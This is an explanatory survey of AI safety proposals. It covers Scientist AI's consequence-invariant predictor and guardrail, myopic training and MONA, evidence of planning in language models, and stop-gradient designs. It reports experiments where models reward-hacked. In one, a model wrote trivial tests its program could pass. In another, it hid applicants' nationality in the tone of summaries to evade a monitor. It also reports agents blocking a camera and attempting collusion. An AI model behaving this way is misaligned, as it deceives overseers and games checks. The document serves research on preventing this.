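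The rewriting matters most when many people repeat a falsehood. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of pages saying that the Earth is flat. Ordinary pretraining on those pages would make a model more likely to say so. With contextualized data, the model learns from each page about the people who make the claim, and doesn't necessarily treat the claim as more probable.

### Estimating whether the claim is true

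The dataset now records what the retailer wrote, but a customer wants to know whether the phone supports 5G. The design therefore adds a hidden, or latent, variable for the plain statement "The A3 phone supports 5G", which is either true or false. In this example, no record gives its value directly. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed X, training must consider the truth of X as part of the explanation for the claim. This gives the predictor practice at estimating truth even on subjects where almost all the data are claims.

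The target for those estimates is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior belief and updating it on all the records:

P_n(statement) = P₀(statement | D_n).

Here D_n is the fixed dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, which would favour causal explanations with short descriptions. The training loss must be zero when the predictor matches the posterior on every question it can receive, and positive otherwise.

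A second trained component, the Explainer, makes the calculation more manageable by proposing hidden statements that might matter, and the predictor estimates how probable they are. For the A3, the Explainer might propose that the retailer copied the feature list from the page of a more expensive model that has 5G.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 0.3 probability that the A3 has 5G and a 0.2 probability that the retailer copied the list. If the retailer copied it, the page says "5G" regardless of the truth. If not, the page is correct. Once the page says "5G", the probability of copying rises to about 0.45. In that case the page provides no information about the A3, and the probability of 5G stays at 0.3. In the other case it is 1. The weighted average is

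0.45 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 1 ≈ 0.68.

Suppose a thousand other shops copy the retailer's page. The copies add no new information about the phone, so a predictor that recognises the copying keeps its probability at 0.68. A network that only imitates text would become more likely to generate the claim that the phone has 5G.

The predictor can answer immediately or average its answers over several sets of proposed statements. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the generator, the component that proposes these statements, may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally. They compare this with proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

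### Keeping consequences out of training

Training a predictor to estimate posteriors well could still favour forecasts for their effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the loss, the weight updates or the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. This applies to observed, predicted and desired effects.

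If developers have five checkpoints of the predictor that forecasts whether a phone will sell out, the rule allows them to keep the one that best fits the fixed dataset. Publishing forecasts from all five for a month and keeping the one with the best score would break the rule, because a checkpoint could win by announcing a 0.80 probability of a sellout if the announcement sent enough customers to the shop to cause one. Choosing the checkpoint whose forecasts caused the least harm would also break it, since that too selects a predictor for its effects.

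This rules out the kind of outer selection that Krueger and colleagues tested in their toy environments. It is also difficult for developers, who normally judge products by how they perform in use. The design allows them to record deployment results, but only as ordinary observations in the dataset for a later training run.

The predictor still has to learn about consequences. It may receive questions such as "What is the probability of a sell-out if the shop announces 0.80?", and training may penalise it for departing from the posterior's answer. One way to organise this uses two losses:

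total loss = J_past(explanations; data) + J_future(forecasts; stop-gradient(explanations)).

The first loss fits the predictor's explanations to the records. The second trains its forecasts to follow from those explanations, and the stop-gradient prevents forecast errors from changing the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this arrangement meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

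The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry under exchanges of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after any such exchange, as long as the question changes in the same way. A consequence-invariant training process treats two predictors alike if they differ only by such an exchange.

A predictor with no stake in outcomes would not choose its forecasts to steer events, even when it could do so and remain accurate. In one example, a counter moves one step left or right at each tick, and the probability of moving right equals the predictor's published forecast whenever that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is correct once announced, so the predictor could steer the counter without losing accuracy. To bring the counter to +5, for instance, it would announce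 0.75 whenever the counter was below +5 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

The setting is symmetric between left and right, so a predictor that announces 0.75 at +3 must announce 0.25 at −3. The predictor that steers towards +5 breaks this rule because it announces 0.75 at both positions. But a predictor that steers the counter towards zero satisfies the rule, because it announces 0.25 at +3 and 0.75 at −3. Symmetry rules out a preference only when the preferred outcome can be exchanged with an equally probable alternative, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

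### Deciding whether to release the answer

The trained predictor produces 0.68 for the A3, but separate software, called the scaffold, decides whether to publish it. People can read and audit the scaffold's code. The scaffold first checks that the number would still be correct after publication, which is the fixed-point condition from the sell-out example. Publishing an estimate doesn't change the phone's hardware, so 0.68 passes.

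The scaffold then runs a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the risk of answering. The designers specify a harmful event H in advance. The guardrail estimates how much publishing the answer would increase the log-odds of H compared with publishing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

For example, suppose H has a probability of 1% if the system stays silent and 1.2% if it answers. The log-odds rise by about 0.18, so a threshold of 0.1 would block the answer. Publishing the 0.68 for the A3 barely affects the probability of any serious harm, so the customer receives it. The comparison assumes that silence is the safer default, which wouldn't be true of a system that warns people of floods, for example.

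Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further limits on public use. People could ask only about facts, and could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. This would rule out the kind of question that prompting a pretrained model depends on.

The guardrail relies on the same kind of prediction it is meant to check. A predictor that underestimates harm will approve its own harmful answers. The safety argument therefore depends on showing that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose underestimates lead it to approve harmful answers.

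### The 2026 safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior P_n is the judge of that increase. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights, so the question is how probable a dangerous result is. Their theorem says that at every step of training

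probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both quantities depend on sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. Nobody knows the real values, but as an invented example, if R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

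In the proof, the dangerous fraction within each band starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Averaging over the bands gives the bound. How useful the bound is depends on how small C_bad and R_shell are, which is supported by argument, not proof.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, assuming that a finite C_bad exists |
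| R_shell is very small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires, but not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of any training signal about consequences |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |
| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
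| Plain factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal support |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose each user's decline depends on 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly approves, so H requires 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, one predictor in 10^20,000 makes them all.

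That number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A single bias that lowers every estimate of psychological harm could produce all 10,000 errors. The design includes questions about harm in the training loss to penalize such a bias. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors could also be much less rare if harmful errors lie in directions where a predictor can vary widely without changing its loss.

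The appendix replaces the simple bound with a more detailed one. Within a band, the dangerous fraction is at most

exp(K_training + K_start + log N − dΨ).

N is the number of error patterns that could produce the harm. dΨ measures how rare each pattern is among predictors with similar loss, where d is the number of independent ways those predictors can differ. K_start accounts for a starting distribution that puts more weight on dangerous predictors than a neutral one would. K_training measures how strongly features that affect training, such as gradients, happen to indicate which predictors are dangerous. The bound is small if dΨ is much larger than the other terms combined.

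Experiments could show that these hopes are wrong. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, and finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. They could also test whether gradients distinguish dangerous predictors from harmless ones with the same loss. If gradients do, this would suggest that training can concentrate on the dangerous ones. Finding neither would be weaker evidence that the hopes are right, because dangerous predictors might be hard to find.

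The paper also gives a simpler result, that the deployed system becomes safe in the limit if the predictor eventually matches the posterior and the posterior behind a guardrail is safe. This result needs no assumption about C_bad, but it does not cover a predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### What the argument leaves out

The bound concerns hidden goals in a single predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, or honest errors caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still miss a hazard that the dataset doesn't reveal. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberately engineered priors and datasets, hostile prompts, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built around a predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement accompanying the paper, describes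 the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Goals that form inside the network

An inner optimiser is a search process that forms inside a trained network and pursues a goal that the training loss did not specify. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the related worry about Scientist AI that agency may emerge naturally, or even almost inevitably, in any sufficiently capable system.

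Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound covers inner optimisers along with every other source of danger. To cause the harm, an inner optimiser would have to make the guardrail underestimate risk on many connected questions. Those errors would move the predictor away from the posterior, and nothing in training would reward them for their effects.

The reply is sound, but it depends mostly on C_bad. Suppose that searching internally helps a network predict complicated events. Training would then favour networks that search, even though it never rewards predictions for their consequences, and some of those networks might direct the search towards something other than accuracy. C_bad measures this kind of accidental link between good prediction and danger, and only experiments on trained predictors could show how strong the link is.

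As a further protection, the predictor keeps no memory between questions. To sustain a long deception, it would have to make compatible errors across separate questions without a record of its earlier answers. This makes coordination harder but not impossible, because the scaffold may include a deployment's history in a question.

### Knowledge that the answers don't reveal

Scientist AI addresses part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge by requiring hidden variables to be statements in ordinary language. An auditor can ask directly whether the A3 has 5G and inspect the statements behind an answer of 0.68. If a stated explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalises.

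It is hard to tell what a plain statement represents in the network. "The A3 phone supports 5G" might represent "well-informed people would say that the A3 supports 5G". The two readings agree in most records but differ where well-informed people are wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the literal reading because a single fact about the phone explains reviews, measurements, translations and contradictions more compactly than a separate account of each speaker. This is plausible for phones, which people can test, but less certain for subjects such as other people's intentions, where the dataset contains almost no direct observations.

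They propose checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether it distinguishes "X" from "somebody said X". They accept that a network could still hold knowledge that never appears in its stated explanations. But they argue that the safety bound doesn't require fully solving this problem, because hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only when it produces the coordinated errors that the bound already counts.

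### Accuracy when forecasts have effects

Scientist AI is supposed to keep consequences out of training without making the predictor ignore how people react to its forecasts, which would make it less accurate. It would do this by treating publication as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. If asked for the probability of a sell-out given an announced forecast of 0.80, the predictor should answer 0.725. The scaffold can then try other forecasts until it finds that 0.70 remains correct when announced.

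If several announcements would be correct, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The choice still affects the world, but auditors can see how the system makes it. If no announcement would be correct, the scaffold can pick the one with the smallest error.

All of this requires accurate answers about announcements that nobody has made, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts have effects and adding the results to the training data. They don't report testing this, and reactions in a toy setting may not reliably show how depositors or investors would react.

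### A posterior that nobody can compute

Exact Bayesian inference would require weighing every causal explanation the system can express. No computer can do this, so the predictor has to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy results hold in the limit of sufficient data and computing power. Before that limit, the system should use wide safety margins and decline to answer when it is uncertain.

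One of those results is that confident errors become rare as training continues. The predictor should less and less often give a probability close to 0 or 1 when the posterior is substantially less certain. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Without that assumption, it provides no guarantee. Setting a safety margin also requires estimating the approximation error, and the paper leaves measuring that error to future work.

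Bengio and colleagues also argue that making approximate predictions doesn't give a predictor a motive to steer events. A predictor with too little computing power makes mistakes, but training still doesn't reward it for steering. This addresses the worry about hidden goals, but ordinary mistakes can still harm users.

### The missing contextualization method

The design depends on software that can turn an enormous body of text into properly attributed records. The 2026 paper states what the software must achieve but provides no finished algorithm. The hard part is deciding what may enter the data as fact. Bengio and colleagues count "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact but class scientific theories that people communicate as claims, and the same distinction has to be made for billions of less familiar sentences.

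Overly cautious errors, such as recording a real measurement as a mere claim, would lose some information. The opposite error is more serious because training would treat a false claim as an observed truth. The paper recommends quality checks and greater uncertainty where the records are suspicious, and it leaves attacks on the software itself to later research.

Contextualization may also make systems less capable. Dung and Mai expect the gap with ordinary language models to be substantial for the foreseeable future, which would give developers a strong reason to choose the ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues answer that the rewritten data contain everything in the original text, with attribution added, so a good enough predictor could in principle recover a language model's next-token probabilities. Although the necessary information is present, a network may not be able to learn as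 much from it for the same training cost, and the paper doesn't test this.

Even so, Dung and Mai judge Scientist AI promising. They assessed seven alignment methods for seven general ways of failing, and Scientist AI was one of the two with the fewest weaknesses. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it than companies afraid of falling behind. Their analysis is theoretical and covers the 2025 version of the design.

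### Experiments so far

The 2026 safety paper contains no experiments. LawZero lists three papers on its research page, and the only one with experimental results tests existing language models, not Scientist AI. The researchers altered a model's activations during one sentence of a text, setting some to zero or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could all locate the change easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given labelled examples in the prompt, the models could also learn to tell the two kinds of change apart.

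This result is relevant to the worry about inner optimisers. Developers sometimes set activations to zero during training (dropout) and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A network that can distinguish dropout from noise might therefore have evidence about whether it is in training, regardless of the text it is given. The result doesn't show that any model uses this evidence to behave differently.

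Larger tests of Scientist AI may follow. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. According to Be Giant's essay *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

A cheaper experiment would combine the two research programmes. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pretrained language model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective, although they say the full design should not start from such a model. Researchers could then compare the fine-tuned model's accuracy and safety with the original's before paying to train a predictor from scratch.

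## Does rewarding only the immediate step keep long-term goals out?

Scientist AI would require a new kind of predictor. A simpler restriction is to keep training agents with reward but count only the reward for the current step. This training never rewards an agent for setting up a later gain. The agent may still learn to plan ahead, though, and a false answer that immediately pleases a customer gets as much reward as before.

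### The return and the single step

Reinforcement learning normally trains a policy to maximise its return, which is the sum of the current reward and all later ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Myopic training keeps only r₁, which amounts to setting γ to zero.

Suppose the shop's assistant helps a customer set up a new phone. If it finishes the job, it gets a reward of 1 and the customer has no reason to come back. If it leaves half the settings undone, it gets 0.7 today and another 0.7 when she returns. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the return from leaving the job unfinished is 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.33, so ordinary reinforcement learning would train the assistant to do that. Myopic training would train it to finish the job, because only the immediate reward counts and 1 is more than 0.7.

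This definition covers only the training signal, so the trained system may still take the future into account. For example, a network could learn to copy a chess grandmaster, with each move scored separately. No score depends on who wins, but a network that copies well will reproduce attacks that the grandmaster prepared ten moves ahead. A language model may likewise have picked up long-term aims from the human text it learned to imitate, and a one-step reward does not necessarily remove them.

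Even an agent that values only the present step might act for the sake of other steps. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses a button that benefits the agent now but takes ten points from it at the next step. If the immediate benefit is one point and the agent assumes that it reasons the same way at every step, it may conclude that if it refrains now, it also refrained at the previous step, so it gives up one point but avoids losing ten. Some of the Q-learning agents that Krueger and colleagues tested reached a similar kind of cooperation between steps by accident, without this reasoning.

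### Approval in place of later rewards

An agent that learned only from immediate rewards would be useless for most long tasks. *MONA*, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), adds foresight through the approval. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses a series of actions to earn a high return in a way its designers would not want, and no single action would be enough. The method should work even when nobody can detect the hack.

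1. Designers divide the task into steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, and it should be small enough for an overseer to judge.
2. The agent acts. The overseer, which may be a person or another model, estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.
3. The training software adds this approval to any immediate reward and reinforces the action according to the total.
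4. Later rewards and the action's real consequences never enter that update.

At each step, the policy therefore maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The agent can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues formalize this using causal diagrams like those Everitt and colleagues drew for oracles. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from an action through every later state to a later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control those states. Under MONA, the arrows relevant to the agent's incentives end at the current step. One leads to the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Consequence-invariant training is stricter because it would also exclude an overseer's predictions about consequences.

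### Writing the tests and then passing them

In the paper's clearest experiment, a model writes the tests used to grade its own program. Each problem is a short programming exercise, such as deciding from three side lengths whether a triangle is isosceles. In the first step, the model writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A second language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the range of cases. In the second step, the first model writes the program, which is scored by the share of those tests it passes. The test score counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

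A model can cheat by writing ten correct tests whose answer is always "true", so that a one-line program that always returns "true" passes them all. The program's scores in this table are invented.

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Credit to the tests in ordinary training | Credit to the tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
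| Ten tests with the answer "true" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with every reward that follows them. A high program score therefore also raises the probability of the tests that led to it, which teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA credits the tests only with their own score, which is the same in both rows. The program's score still trains the model to write programs that pass, and passing varied tests usually requires solving the problem.

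Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA, using the same scores for both. Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on held-out tests that the model had not written. Models trained with MONA also tried easy tests during training, but the training did not reinforce the habit. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. This may have changed what it explored, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

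### Loans, a camera and an auction

In the second environment, a model decides on synthetic loan applications and should ignore the applicant's nationality. It first rewrites the application without that detail, while a monitor penalises any mention of it. It then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A model could therefore raise its score by hiding information about nationality in the rewritten text.

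In an experiment with five runs per method, ordinary training taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, and the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, performance fell sharply. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the summary described her finances as sound. The summary for an English applicant with identical figures included a warning that she had almost no money to spare. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

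The monitor seems to have mattered less than the design suggests. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can create a hidden signal between two steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes the model to hide the signal.

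The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns one point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The episode is supposed to end after one box, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. An agent can block the camera's view with one box and eventually push both into the hole.

Here the researchers calculated policies from a table of values instead of training a language model, so they could vary how far ahead the agent looked. They took the approval from a policy that did the task properly. A one-step agent with this approval left the camera alone, while agents with long horizons blocked it. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

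A fourth environment, reported only in an appendix, gave inconclusive results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Agents trained this way tried several ways to collude, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but then settled into the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA. The researchers blame the learning setup, which was more complicated than in the other environments. It is therefore still unknown whether MONA prevents collusion between separate agents.

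### Where approval comes from

MONA loses its advantage if approval depends on actual outcomes. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by passing it to a frozen decision-making model and checking the resulting decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to that tone.

A better forecaster can cause a similar problem. An overseer might consult a prediction market on how well a summary will score. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they expected it to score well. The safest overseer in the paper's ranking approves an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally, but this rule also limits the agent most.

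It is still an open question how much information about outcomes the approval signal can safely contain. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies this by reproducing the public camera environment and adding approval learned by a model.

### What the restriction costs

An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to discover good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. When AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a blunder. A human overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, and MONA would then have trained the program not to play it.

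The agent can still outperform the people who train it. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfectly optimising MONA's objective then yields at least as much expected reward as the expert's own policy. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy too. Such approval is hard to obtain, because whoever supplies it would already have to know the long-term value of every action.

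In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They recommended it for later systems whose strategies people might not understand, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Is next-token training already myopic?

Pretraining looks like a natural example of myopic training. The loss at each position depends only on the next token, and no prediction can change the text that follows.

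The computation behind each prediction is less myopic. Most language models are transformers, which store activations at each position and read them at later positions through a mechanism called attention. If an activation at the third word helps to predict the tenth, the tenth word's loss also adjusts the weights that produced that activation. The full update is a sum over pairs of positions:

total gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂(loss at position j) / ∂(weights as used at position i).

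The terms with j greater than i train the network to prepare for later tokens, even if the preparation is useless at position i.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) made an early attempt to measure how the loss at later positions shapes computation at earlier ones. They placed a stop-gradient on earlier activations, so that each position could read them but its loss could not change how the network computed them. If performance fell, the ordinary network must have been computing things in advance for later use, which they called pre-caching. If it didn't, later positions were reusing what earlier ones had computed for their own predictions, which they called breadcrumbs.

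The first test was an artificial task that rewards preparation. At some positions, the network had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the output at that position doesn't require it. Networks with ordinary training learned this method and made very small errors. Myopic networks did little or no better than a program that always answered zero.

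On real text, myopic training did only slightly worse than ordinary training. GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic version gave the actual next token about 11% less probability, on a geometric average. A version that could read nothing from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of what GPT-2 used from earlier text was therefore breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

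### Planned rhymes

In 2025, Anthropic reported much more direct evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model received the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers split the model's activations into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

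Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted features for another word, the line ended in that word in 70% of the 25 poems they tried. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through the later stages of training, so the finding doesn't show what pretraining alone produces.

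Smaller open models plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. They had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model needs to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely.

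The same models planned little when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from activations at the line break before it. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the other poem's rhyme in 63% of samples. The swap had almost no effect in all the other models, because their rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the effect in Gemma to five attention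 heads, components that move information between positions.

Reading a future word from a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model is using a plan. This weakens the case for planning in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which used probes to read features of a whole reply, such as its length or final multiple-choice answer, before the model had written it. Hanna and Ameisen argue that successful probing of this kind doesn't establish planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead models prepare depends on the task.

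Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead shows that a system trained largely on next-token prediction can work backwards from a later result, though this is far from pursuing a goal in the world. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could strengthen this ability. In pretraining, the text continues with the correct word even after the model makes a bad prediction, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to continue from the words it chose.

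### Ngo's case against myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who argued against myopic training in 2020. One of his objections is that it makes the supervisor's job too hard. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the reply before giving a reward, and the algorithm assigns credit back to the email. A supervisor who gives approval instead has to predict the recipient's response immediately. This is especially hard when the agent tries something new, which is also when a capable agent would be most useful.

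Defenders of myopic training reply that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because waiting a century to reward one action is impractical. They would rather leave the prediction to a trusted overseer than to the agent. But they accept that the overseer, perhaps a person working with several AI systems, must be more capable than the agent. If the agent is more capable, they don't expect myopic training to do much better than ordinary training.

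Ngo also showed that approval can be converted into ordinary reward. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, define

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next situation).

When an agent with a long horizon adds up these rewards, the later approvals cancel out, so the agent chooses the same actions as a myopic agent trained on M. If perfect approval is safe, then an equally safe ordinary reward exists, and myopia adds no further safety.

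The defenders accept that this is true when feedback is perfect, but argue that mistakes in reward are more dangerous than mistakes in approval. A long-horizon agent can find a sequence of actions that exploits a small error in its reward. In one case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

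Ngo answers that approval must depend on outcomes to be useful. A supervisor who approves of anything that will lead to more berries will also approve of gaining power if power helps collect berries. If the supervisor waits to see the results before approving, a plan that manipulates the supervisor can earn approval for every step. Defenders of rewarding only the immediate step respond that the supervisor would object if they saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries, and that many separate approvals would have to combine to produce a dangerous plan.

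The MONA experiments support part of each position. When both methods used the same scores, one-step training avoided hacks that models learned under ordinary training, as the defenders would expect. When approval depended on outcomes, a hack returned, as Ngo had warned. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and a good first step was easy to recognise, so they don't show how well approval would work for Ngo's email, where the value of an action is hard to judge in advance. Both sides agree that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a system that thinks only about the present.

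### The effect on beliefs

Myopic training rewards an action only for its immediate consequences. If the shop's assistant exaggerates how hard a phone is to repair, and the customer pays for help a month later, that payment doesn't reinforce the exaggeration.

The false "yes" about 5G takes only one step, so an overseer can still reward it by approving it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent this kind of sycophancy.

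Hindsight feedback, one proposed remedy for single-step deception, conflicts with MONA's central rule. It shows overseers a simulated outcome before they judge a reply. If they saw the customer discover that her new phone has no 5G, for example, they would mark down the false "yes". But making approval depend on outcomes can bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge actions in advance and to address single-step deception in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

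Rewarding only the immediate step also leaves the world model and the policy in the same weights, so approval for a false "yes" to the question of whether a phone has 5G can still shift the network's estimate of which phones have it.

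## Can separate heads or blocked gradients shield a world model from reward?

Designers can restrict which weights reward trains so that it doesn't directly change a network's estimates. But a world model that learns nothing from the task may be of little use to the policy.

### Trunk, heads and the stop-gradient

Networks that do several jobs often have a shared body, called the trunk, and a small output module for each job, called a head. The trunk turns an input into a list of activations z. In the shop's assistant, a prediction head could turn z into a probability that the phone has 5G, and an action head could turn the same z into a reply.

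Training adjusts the trunk's weights w to lower the prediction loss L and raise the reward R. Each update moves w in the direction

−(∂L/∂z)(∂z/∂w) + (∂R/∂z)(∂z/∂w).

The first term comes from the prediction head and the second from the action head. Separate heads do not remove the second term. The reward signal passes back through the action head into the trunk and pushes z towards whatever makes pleasing replies more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar interference between a policy and a network that estimates its future reward. When one head's loss dominates, the shared features suit that head at the other's expense.

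With a stop-gradient, the action head receives a copy of z that has the same values but passes no gradient back. The trunk's update is then only

−(∂L/∂z)(∂z/∂w).

The action head can still use everything the trunk computes, but the reward trains only the head's own weights.

### A model with one weight

Suppose the trunk is a single number w, the assistant's estimate of how many days a phone's battery lasts. The true figure is 1, so the prediction loss is (w − 1)²/2. Customers like long battery life, which adds a reward of 0.3w. Training minimises

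(w − 1)²/2 − 0.3w.

The slope of this expression is (w − 1) − 0.3, which is zero at w = 1.3. The belief settles there because the slopes of the data and reward terms cancel.

Now suppose the policy has its own weight b, an offset added to the estimate w, so that the customer hears w + b. The reward is 0.3(w + b), and a penalty of b²/2 discourages large offsets. If a stop-gradient blocks the reward from reaching w, only the prediction loss trains the belief, which settles at 1.0, while the offset settles at 0.3.

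| Design | Belief (w) | Offset (b) | What the customer hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared weight | 1.3 | None | 1.3 |
| Shared weight and offset, nothing blocked | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Shared weight and offset, reward blocked from w | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The stop-gradient protects the belief but does not correct the distorted report. The customer hears 1.3 days with or without it, as long as the unprotected design has no offset. With the stop-gradient, however, a supervisor can measure the exaggeration by comparing the report with the prediction head's 1.0. In the other two designs, the network no longer contains the correct figure.

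### Partial walls

The example assumes that prediction training continues alongside the reward, but in much of RLHF it doesn't. Without the prediction loss, only the reward acts on the shared weight, so nothing stops the estimate from rising.

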